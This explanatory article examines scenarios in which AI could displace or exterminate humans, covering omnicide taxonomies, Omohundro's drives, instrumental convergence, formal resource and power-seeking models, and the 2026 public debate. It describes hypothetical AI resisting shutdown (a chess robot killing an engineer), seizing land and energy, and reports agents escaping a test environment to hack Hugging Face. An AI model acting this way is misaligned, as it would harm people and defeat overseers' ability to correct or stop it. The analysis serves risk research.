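# Could AI displace humans by disrupting infrastructure and taking resources?

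## What do these scenarios claim?

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could displace humans from their current position on Earth and perhaps drive them extinct. They describe two ways this might happen. In one, a powerful AI system disables infrastructure, meaning the shared systems that supply electricity, communications, water, fuel, transport and payments, and people die or lose control of events as a result. In the other, infrastructure keeps working, but AI systems, and the companies and governments that run them, take a growing share of the land, energy and income that people live on, until too little is left. Both are hypotheses about AI systems more capable than today's.

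Arguments about these scenarios often go wrong because people mix up what an AI is aiming at, how people lose out, and how bad the final state is. Evidence on one rarely settles the others.

### Hostile and indifferent AI

Most of the scenarios involve AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves using software tools. An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps with something else. "Wants" is shorthand here for how the system selects its actions. An AI that runs a copper mine might have copper output as its final goal and a bigger electricity supply as an instrumental one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

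A hostile AI aims to harm or remove people, whether someone told it to or it came to that aim itself. For example, an AI that follows a terrorist group's instruction to spread a lethal virus is hostile. An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. The mining system would be indifferent if it drained a town's river to cool its machinery. People usually expect trouble from an indifferent AI because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

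One system can combine the two kinds. Israel Hayom (2026) described the extreme case, in which an AI treats killing humans as one more step toward its objective. Such an AI's final goal still isn't about people, but it plans to kill them, as a hostile AI would.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman classify "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended them. They wrote one story for each of five categories: unintended omnicide, and omnicide intended by a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on that list. They also count an omnicide as intended if somebody meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result, a rule they borrow from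 homicide law.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become the main producers and consumers, and the majority of voters. Solar panels and machine infrastructure replace farmland, and most people starve. | Indifferent |
| States | Rival countries hand their defence to drone fleets with fixed orders to retaliate. Each clash sets off a larger one, up to a world war. | Hostile, on human orders |
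| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One of them releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. | Hostile, on human orders |
| Individuals | Small groups that wish humanity dead rehearse the attack with AI systems in simulated worlds, then carry it out. | Hostile, on human orders |
| The AI itself | AI systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war with the help of human allies, and build an economy that needs no people. They then harvest living things, humans included, for materials and fuel. | Indifferent in its final goal, hostile in its plan |

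In the last story, AI systems built to run companies kill the survivors deliberately but without ill will, for much the same reason that a builder clears a wood. Intent and ill will therefore need separate treatment. The first story also involves more force than its label suggests. Machines kill human protesters "as pests", and the case counts as unintended only because most other people die from hunger and other side effects of the machine economy.

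Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities to avoid and don't assign them probabilities. Some of the stories include very large steps. The starvation story, for example, requires farming to stop almost everywhere within a few years, with no government able or willing to keep fields for its own citizens. The taxonomy also leaves out falling birth rates and any future in which people survive without power.

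### Sudden attack and slow crowding out

Displacement means that people lose the land, energy, food or income they live on to AI systems, and it may end in disempowerment or extinction. In a sudden attack, an AI deliberately disables the systems people depend on. For instance, it might bring down electricity and telephone networks in many countries on the same night so that nobody can organise to switch it off. Slow crowding out is displacement without such an attack. For example, data centres in a region might outbid households for electricity year after year.

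For an attack to be something that a capable AI would choose, four things have to be true of it:

1. The AI has goals that conflict with human survival. People must stand in its way, or live on something it can use.
2. It can disrupt vital systems, widely enough and for long enough that people cannot simply repair them.
3. It can keep itself running afterwards. Computers need electricity, spare parts and technicians, so an AI that wrecks the grid wrecks its own supply too. The exception is a self-sufficient AI, which can power, repair and reproduce its own hardware without human labour.
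4. No better deal with people is available. If people would hand over most of what the AI is after in return for peace, a war is a poor way to get it.

The claim requires all four links to hold, so refuting any one of them is enough to refute it. Its probability is the product of the links' probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links hold. As an illustration, if each link had even odds, the claim would have a one in sixteen chance of being true, or about 6%.

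But staying in operation and striking a good deal matter only to an AI that has some use for the future and reasons well about it. A hostile AI whose final goal is the death of people might accept its own end, and a badly designed system might attack without accounting for its dependence on the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a single action could start a process that continues with no further AI involvement. A self-defeating attack needs only the conflicting goals and the means of disruption, though this leaves open how much damage it could do before the AI itself failed.

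Slow crowding out can happen without most of the steps in this chain. AI doesn't need the ability to disrupt infrastructure, which keeps working throughout. It also doesn't need goals that target people, because ordinary goals such as profit, spread over thousands of firms, would be enough. And since nobody decides to fight, no AI has to choose between a war and a deal. But the slow version still has to assume that machines become more self-sufficient over time, because as long as they need human workers, those workers have wages and can go on strike. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots have taken over nearly all paid work before the farmland is lost.

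The slow version instead requires AI systems to outcompete people for the things people need to survive, and governments to let it happen. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, this happens because robots get the vote, which leaves humans a minority of the electorate.

An AI could also combine the two routes by waiting until a machine economy no longer needed people and only then attacking them, as in the last row of the table. If the AI means to survive, this order makes far more sense than attacking first and building the machine economy afterwards.

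### Collapse, disempowerment and extinction

People who give odds on AI "doom" are often talking about different events. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The published guesses vary partly because of these different definitions and partly because people disagree about the risk. They range from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs.

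Societal collapse is a large and lasting decline in the organisation, technology and trade that sustain modern life. An example would be power grids and payment systems staying down for years while survivors go back to farming by hand. Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. The humans late in Critch and Tsimerman's last story are disempowered, although they live pleasant, entertained lives under AI rulers. Extinction means that no living human remains, so a disaster that killed billions but spared one island would not count.

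None of these follows automatically from another. Humans are numerous and live almost everywhere, and Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND argued in Scientific American that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki build their whole analysis on such gaps. They count three permanent endings (extinction, a collapse that is beyond repair, and permanent disempowerment) and two broad routes to them, one through a catastrophe and one through a gradual loss of human agency. Their accounting, slightly simplified, is

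P(permanent ending) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent ending without a catastrophe)

where Q is the chance that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, still avoids all three endings. They put in no numbers. With invented ones, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 95% would give 1% from the catastrophe route, and gradual disempowerment would come on top. Someone who shows that power grids are fragile has raised the first factor and has said nothing yet about Q.

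In these scenarios, the risk from an AI that acts by itself depends on its capability, its autonomy, its access to outside systems, its persistence over time, its ability to anticipate and get around opposition, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. These factors have to be examined in each case, and a disaster need not involve all of them. Human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers are separate pathways, which may require very little autonomy from the AI. One possible sequence for an AI with the wrong goals involves six failures: the technical work meant to give it the right goals fails, followed by testing, containment, governance, intervention once trouble starts, and recovery. A barrier that works at any point can stop the sequence.

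Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways infrastructure can fail that can look identical from outside. In a common-mode failure, several services fail under the same conditions because they share a weakness, as might happen if many utilities relied on the same AI component. In a cascading failure, one part of a system fails and causes others to fail. Cascades become hard to stop when they disrupt repairs. For example, a communications failure slows the emergency crews, and the delay prolongs the communications failure. A society in that state may still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them to the right place. Sienicki and Sienicki nevertheless hold that widespread failure would not by itself establish any of the permanent endings, and that a failure to recover by a particular date does not show that recovery is impossible.

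Their framework is conceptual. They say that none of its variables has a measured scale, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely these scenarios are. It is mainly useful for spotting arguments that jump from a blackout to extinction without explaining the steps in between.

### Origins, and the debate of September 2026

The idea is older than the computer. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, manufactured workers revolt. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two early statements of the technical version. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors, and in 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that capable goal-directed systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought such arguments to a wide readership. In its best-known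 example, an AI consumes the world's resources to make paper clips but, unlike Čapek's robots, has no grievance against humans. A 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its current name, "gradual disempowerment".

The subject reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon expected superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in Klare, 2026, *How AI Could Kill Us All*). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI systems the right goals, agreed publicly and put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. NDTV also reported a part of Hubinger's reply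 that many retellings left out. Hubinger said that the risk from present models is low, and that the worry is a vastly more capable AI that emerges as AI systems improve themselves.

Little of this was new, but it drew far more attention than before. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. American opinion had turned against data centres early in the year, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey 77% of respondents were worried about higher electricity rates. People already arguing with AI companies over power supplies could easily come to believe a story about AI taking resources. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*,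 points to a more direct cause. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, which gave the public a concrete case of AI out of control.

Politicians responded to the warning within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". This attention isn't evidence for or against the warning. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

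The main complaint was vagueness. Forlini objected that Coxon named no project to stop and produced no documents. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that Coxon partly conceded this, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The article also quoted a harsher critic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Guerrero-Saade called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they appeal to the leading labs because they help with recruiting. That may well be true of the labs, but it doesn't affect whether the arguments are sound, and Coxon gave up Anthropic shares on leaving.

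Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the charge of science fiction exposes a real weakness in some discussions, which describe the motives and strategies of future machines in more detail than the evidence allows. They reply that research on industrial accidents and linked infrastructure supports some of the mechanisms in these stories independently of AI. That research supports the claim that failures spread, but it falls well short of showing that humanity would never recover. The charge is strongest against the attack scenario, because anyone who predicts that an AI will bring down the power supply needs to explain how the AI would survive the blackout. It applies less to slow crowding out, since companies already compete with households for land and electricity.

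## Why would an AI with no ill will towards people take what they need?

An AI that is indifferent to people can still threaten them if the things they need to live would help it reach its final goal. The usual argument is that more energy, matter and computing power make almost any goal easier to reach, and that high intelligence doesn't guarantee a system will care who gets hurt while it collects these resources.

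### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a machine with a harmless goal will be harmful unless its designers take care. He expected advanced AI systems of any design to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The standard illustration is the chess-playing robot in Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Its utility function, the score by which it ranks outcomes, rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it acts to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects a particular engineer to keep trying, its best plan may be to kill the engineer, because its utility function doesn't penalize murder. It would also put copies of itself in several places, and it would resist an upgrade that made it play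 checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

The robot needs computers to run on and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it can gain from breaking into other machines and robbing banks. Omohundro lists ways to get resources that someone else owns, from trade to theft and murder. The robot has no reason to prefer the peaceful ways unless they take fewer resources or are safer. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which Omohundro gave at a conference in 2008, lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), all of which people need too.

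Much of this argument depends on the robot being a consistent maximiser, and Omohundro gave a reason to expect that. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to redesign itself would look for such inconsistencies and remove them. It would then behave like the rational agent of economics, which chooses actions to maximise expected utility, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. Bostrom (2012) was less sure in *The Superintelligent Will*, because an agent that rarely meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

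Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) calls it a major mistake to conclude that even simple chess algorithms are dangerous. This criticism is fair for ordinary chess programs, which search only through board positions and so can't consider being unplugged. Omohundro's robot differs because it models the world beyond the board, including its own power supply, and can act there. Omohundro's argument therefore applies only to systems that plan in the real world.

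### Intelligence and final goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would not necessarily see that ruining the world for the sake of chess is pointless or wrong. The thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples include an AI that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates the decimals of pi forever.

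Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and doesn't include wisdom. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an AI might lack the ability to understand them and still be an excellent engineer.

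The orthogonality thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system has no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Bostrom separately makes the more debatable claim that a goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values. Without some claim of that sort, the thesis implies only that we can't count on an intelligent AI to care about people, and leaves open how likely an indifferent one is.

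The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's version of Omohundro's drives. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

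"Many" and "likely" allow for exceptions, and Bostrom gives some. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or can't turn raw matter into anything useful, may decide that getting more isn't worth the effort. An agent that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything within reach may have nothing left to take.

A modest goal does not reliably stop an AI from taking resources. An AI told to make 32 paper clips could make them and then repeatedly check that there really are 32, gathering more equipment for each round. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but a maximiser with no better option would carry on. Even a small penalty for using equipment would eventually stop it, because the penalty would come to outweigh the benefit of another check.

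Bostrom also warned against trusting an AI because it has behaved well so far. An AI that calculates pi may get the most digits by cooperating with people. If its situation changed and it expected to get more digits by destroying them, its behaviour would change at once.

### Three routes from indifference to harm

Yudkowsky (2007) summed up the argument in a much-quoted sentence from his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". The passage assumes that the AI already has molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical means of building things atom by atom, and that it can rearrange whatever it likes.

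Human bodies make up a tiny part of the world's matter, so an AI's use for their atoms explains little of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long supported Yudkowsky's work, gave a fuller answer in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which describes three ways people could die.

People and other living things store energy that an AI could release by burning them, and they occupy land that it could use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) estimates that an average square metre of land holds on the order of 100 million joules in plants and other living matter, and receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Burning everything alive on a plot would therefore yield, once, about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. A year of sunlight provides more than thirty times that amount.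 For an AI that plans far ahead, the land is more useful than the living matter on it, so people would lose their fields and pastures long before the AI had a use for the atoms in their bodies.

People could also interfere. Those who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another that might match the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than protecting everything from whatever they build next or watching them closely enough to stop them. One commenter on the post replied that this motive is most plausible for a fairly weak AI, since a very powerful one could guard against people with almost no effort.

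The remaining route, through side effects, requires the least of an AI because the AI needs no plan involving people. For example, an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would leave Earth to freeze. The same commenter thought another version was more plausible and more important, in which machines industrialise so fast that their by-products wreck the climate.

Soares wrote the post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and told critics more than once that it doesn't by itself show that AI will probably kill everyone. That conclusion also requires that AI won't care about people even slightly. Soares believes it won't, but several critics doubted this because sparing people would take very little of a powerful AI's resources. More recently, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds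 It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end".

### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also turned the argument into a small mathematical model. It works as follows:

1. The universe consists of separate regions. Each has a state, which describes everything in it. People live in one of them, region *h*.
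2. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allotted there. Technology counts as a resource, so an agent without spacecraft can do nothing in distant regions.
3. Each action may change the region's state, and may use up resources or produce new ones.
4. When the agent finally stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It chooses whichever feasible plan gives the highest total.

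The agent is indifferent to region *h* if the score for *h* is the same whatever happens there. It then acts in *h* only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that may need some resources to start but returns all of them and produces something extra. Solar panels are their example, since the energy they collect eventually exceeds the energy it took to make them.

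Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach outside *h* with no additional resources. Suppose a better plan for the other regions would score *V*, but needs resources that a cheap lunch in *h* can supply. The cheap lunch must not use anything that the better plan has already committed elsewhere. The theorem then states that if

*V* > *u*

every optimal plan extracts something from *h*. A second version covers agents that do care about *h* to some extent. If *Δ* is the largest difference that the state of *h* can make to the agent's score, the same conclusion holds whenever

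*V* > *u* + *Δ*.

The proof is short. A plan that extracts nothing from *h* scores at most *u* in the other regions, plus the best possible score in *h*. The better plan scores *V* in the other regions, plus at least the worst possible score in *h*. The best and worst scores in *h* differ by *Δ*, so if *V* exceeds *u* by more than *Δ*, the better plan has the higher total score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

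"Extracts something" is a weak conclusion, though, because it would be true even if the agent took only one lump of coal from the human region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support the stronger claim, that the agent strips the region almost bare, with a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1, and its score is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about region *h*, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to convert, every optimal plan burns all the bits in *h* except perhaps one, because the agent could burn any two remaining bits to improve its score elsewhere.

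In the other half of the example, the agent does care about *h*, but it still doesn't leave the region alone. It turns some bits there into 1s and burns others until at most one 0 remains. Inhabitants who liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it whether or not the agent cared about *h*. An AI that values something about the place where people live can remake it as thoroughly as one that values nothing there, so to protect people, an AI has to care about what they themselves need.

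### A worked example

*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, states that the agent extracts resources if they are more useful to it than what it must use up to get them. As an invented example, suppose the human region would yield 10 units of energy, exploiting it would use up 3, and each unit gained would add one point to the agent's score elsewhere. An indifferent agent would gain 7 points by going ahead.

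| Situation | Net gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent, no resistance | 10 − 3 = 7 | Takes the region |
| Indifferent agent, resistance costs it 5 | 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 | Takes the region |
| Indifferent agent, resistance costs it 8 | 10 − 3 − 8 = −1 | Leaves it alone |
| No resistance, agent counts the harm to people as a loss of 5 | 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 | Takes the region |
| No resistance, agent counts the harm to people as a loss of 9 | 10 − 3 − 9 = −2 | Leaves it alone |

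Resistance and concern for people both reduce the agent's gain from going ahead, and either one protects the region once it exceeds 7. Resistance may protect less as the AI grows stronger, because resistance that reduces a weak agent's gain by 8 might barely reduce a powerful one's. Concern doesn't shrink like that as long as the agent's goals stay fixed, but a larger yield can outweigh it. If better technology raised the yield to 20, an agent that counted the harm as a loss of 9 would still gain 8 by going ahead.

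Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI can take resources from both Earth and space, in answer to Frank Tipler's suggestion that it would ignore Earth because there is so much more elsewhere. If the asteroid belt is worth 1,000 to the agent and the human region is worth 7, taking both is worth 1,007. The abundance of space does help people when the agent can't do everything at once, by delaying it. If the agent has only 3 units to invest and they would earn 30 among the asteroids, it goes there first and leaves the human region alone until it has another 3 units to spare.

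The table also assumes that the agent takes either all of the region or none of it. Suppose instead that 4 of the 10 units come from an empty desert at a cost of 1, and the other 6 from farmland at a cost of 2. Only the loss of the farmland harms anyone, and the agent counts that harm as a loss of 5. Taking everything still gains it 2, but taking only the desert gains it 3, so it leaves the farmland. The theorem applies here, because the whole region yields 7 after costs, which is more than 5. The agent does extract something from the human region, as the theorem predicts, but it does so without hurting anyone.

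### What the model takes for granted

The argument depends mostly on two assumptions, that the AI is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to people and that it tries to achieve its goals as fully as possible. The model assumes both without proving them. About indifference, Benson-Tilsen and Soares can only say what follows if an AI has no preferences about people.

On the second, they concede that literal maximisation would require near omniscience. They expect a powerful system that only approximates maximisation to strip the same regions if it can work out how, but they have no theorem about such systems. Sienicki and Sienicki add that training a system with rewards doesn't establish that it will maximise those rewards in use. They place a similar limit on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which concerns optimal behaviour in a different kind of model.

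A less obvious assumption is that the agent stands outside its own universe, so nothing that happens in a region can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. The model therefore captures the first of Soares's routes, in which people occupy something useful, much better than the second, in which they might switch the AI off or build a rival. The model also scores only the final state, so suffering along the way has no effect on the agent's choice.

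A reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary of the paper, objected to the claim that anyone had proven instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about the real world and a toy model can't prove it. Someone still has to check how much the result depends on the model's details and how closely the model resembles reality. The same reader expected the pattern to appear in many toy models and to matter in practice. That seems a fair reading of the result. The result does make the argument precise enough to show what would have to be false for people to be safe.

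### Why real resources are never free

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are "never detrimental", because they can only increase an agent's freedom of action. Sienicki and Sienicki set out when this is true. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an AI can follow now, and let Π₂ contain all of those plans and some new ones. Then

best expected value in Π₂ ≥ best expected value in Π₁.

Extra resources give an AI more plans to choose from. If the new plans are bad, the AI can ignore them and follow the plan it already preferred. As long as its old plans still work as well as before, the extra resources leave it no worse off. They may not leave it better off either. An AI that has finished its only task, for example, gains nothing from a second data centre.

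The proviso about prices rarely holds outside the mathematics. Sienicki and Sienicki note that acquiring resources may take time, change the environment and provoke responses. Suppose an AI that runs a copper mine applies for a second power line. The application takes months, the neighbours object, and the regulator asks why the mine needs so much electricity and restricts its existing supply. The AI's old plans are now worth less, and the inequality no longer applies, so even a pure maximiser might do better not to apply for the second line.

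Such costs protect people only for as long as they last. Bostrom expected the cost of acquiring resources from space to fall steeply as technology matured, and an AI with its own power plants and factories would need few permits on Earth. AI systems therefore have the least reason to take people's resources while they still rely on people for electricity, money and permission, and more reason as that reliance ends.

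## Does the argument show that AI would go as far as displacing people?

An agent can find something useful without doing everything possible to get it. A mining company would profit from its rival's copper but seldom tries to steal it. Similarly, land and energy could help an AI with almost any goal, but the AI might still stop well short of taking so much that people had nothing left to live on. Philosophers who have examined the argument since 2021 disagree mainly about whether it shows that an AI would take that much.

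### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a leading version of the full argument. It consists of six claims about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.
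2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
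6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in April 2021, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Large-scale displacement would be one form of the disempowerment Carlsmith describes, since people who had lost most of their land, energy and income to AI systems would have little say over their future.

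The philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that claims 3 and 4 rest on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith expects some systems to seek power because power helps with many goals, and safe systems are hard to build because it is hard to think of a useful goal that power wouldn't help with. Carlsmith tried to avoid assuming an agent that maximises a utility function, so his argument requires less than the model with regions and resources did. It requires AI systems that plan and have an incentive to gain and keep power. But an incentive can be weak, and other considerations can outweigh it.

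### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often make under the single name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power and resources, would raise the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

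Bostrom's statement of the thesis moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence. Thorstad objects that agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Gallow gives a milder example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, who won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

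Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far an AI would go. Most people pursue money by going to work, a few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad notes that world domination doesn't even appeal to most people. The AI that runs a copper mine could likewise pursue its goal by moderate or extreme means. More electricity would raise its output, so it might apply for a second power line. Taking over the regional grid and cutting off power to the towns would be far more extreme, and the application would be poor evidence that the AI would do it.

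The bank example works because Thorstad's values rule out robbery. An indifferent AI, by definition, has no values that concern people, so the example doesn't show that such an AI would hold back. It does show that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why AI systems would be indifferent, or close to it.

Thorstad's claim may also be stronger than Carlsmith needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth claim is only about some deployed systems. A few dangerous systems could be enough to justify precautions, just as banks have vaults although most people would never rob one. But if only a few systems are dangerous, defenders of the argument still have to explain why those few lack the restraint that the others have.

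### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

Many sceptics found informal arguments unconvincing, so some researchers looked for a proof. The most influential result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021).

Their agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows whichever plan earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

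Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can earn from *s* onwards. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

They also need to define "most" reward functions, since there are infinitely many. They take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They say that most reward functions favour one choice over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles make that choice better as make it worse. Suppose that staying in a building keeps open a copy of every future that leaving does, plus some others. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour staying, given some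 conditions on how the states connect.

Shutdown is the important application, because an agent that has been switched off stays in one state for ever. Take an AI that cares only about where it ends up. If it lets its operators shut it down, the result is outcome A. If it stays on, it can choose between outcomes B and C. The six ways of assigning the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best choice |
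|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, or two-thirds. The fraction is the same for any random way of assigning rewards that treats the three outcomes alike and never produces ties, because each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. If staying on led to nine outcomes instead of two, it would be best nine times in ten.

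Staying on also gives the AI more power. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, outcome A is worth 1/2 on average, while the better of B and C is worth 2/3 on average. (This 2/3 is an average reward, and only happens to equal the odds above.)

The definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In it, one position can reach three final outcomes and has a power of 3/4, while another can reach only two of those three and has a power of 2/3. An agent with random rewards heads for the more powerful position only one time in three, because that position is a detour on the way to the two outcomes that both can reach.

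"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around. It acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal, that real tasks hide much of the relevant information, and that designers try to choose good reward functions. It adds that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in the paper's sense would disempower others.

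### Why avoiding shutdown isn't yet catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the theorem supports the wrong part of Carlsmith's argument. If an AI were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply stop it. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the AI would try. Power in this sense only means being well placed to reach one's goals, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would want that too. An AI's desire to stay on would lead it to disempower people only if it had to defeat them to stay on.

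Thorstad also criticises the method of counting outcomes. Suppose that, instead of switching the AI off, the operators offer it Dreamland, a closed world of 100 states, each a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely among these states but can never leave. In the small case above, 100 of the 102 outcomes would now be in Dreamland, so about 98% of shuffled reward functions would favour going there. If that prediction is sound, operators could avoid the danger simply by offering Dreamland. But if an intelligent AI would refuse, because it would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will do. That would also cast doubt on the two-thirds result, which came from the same kind of count.

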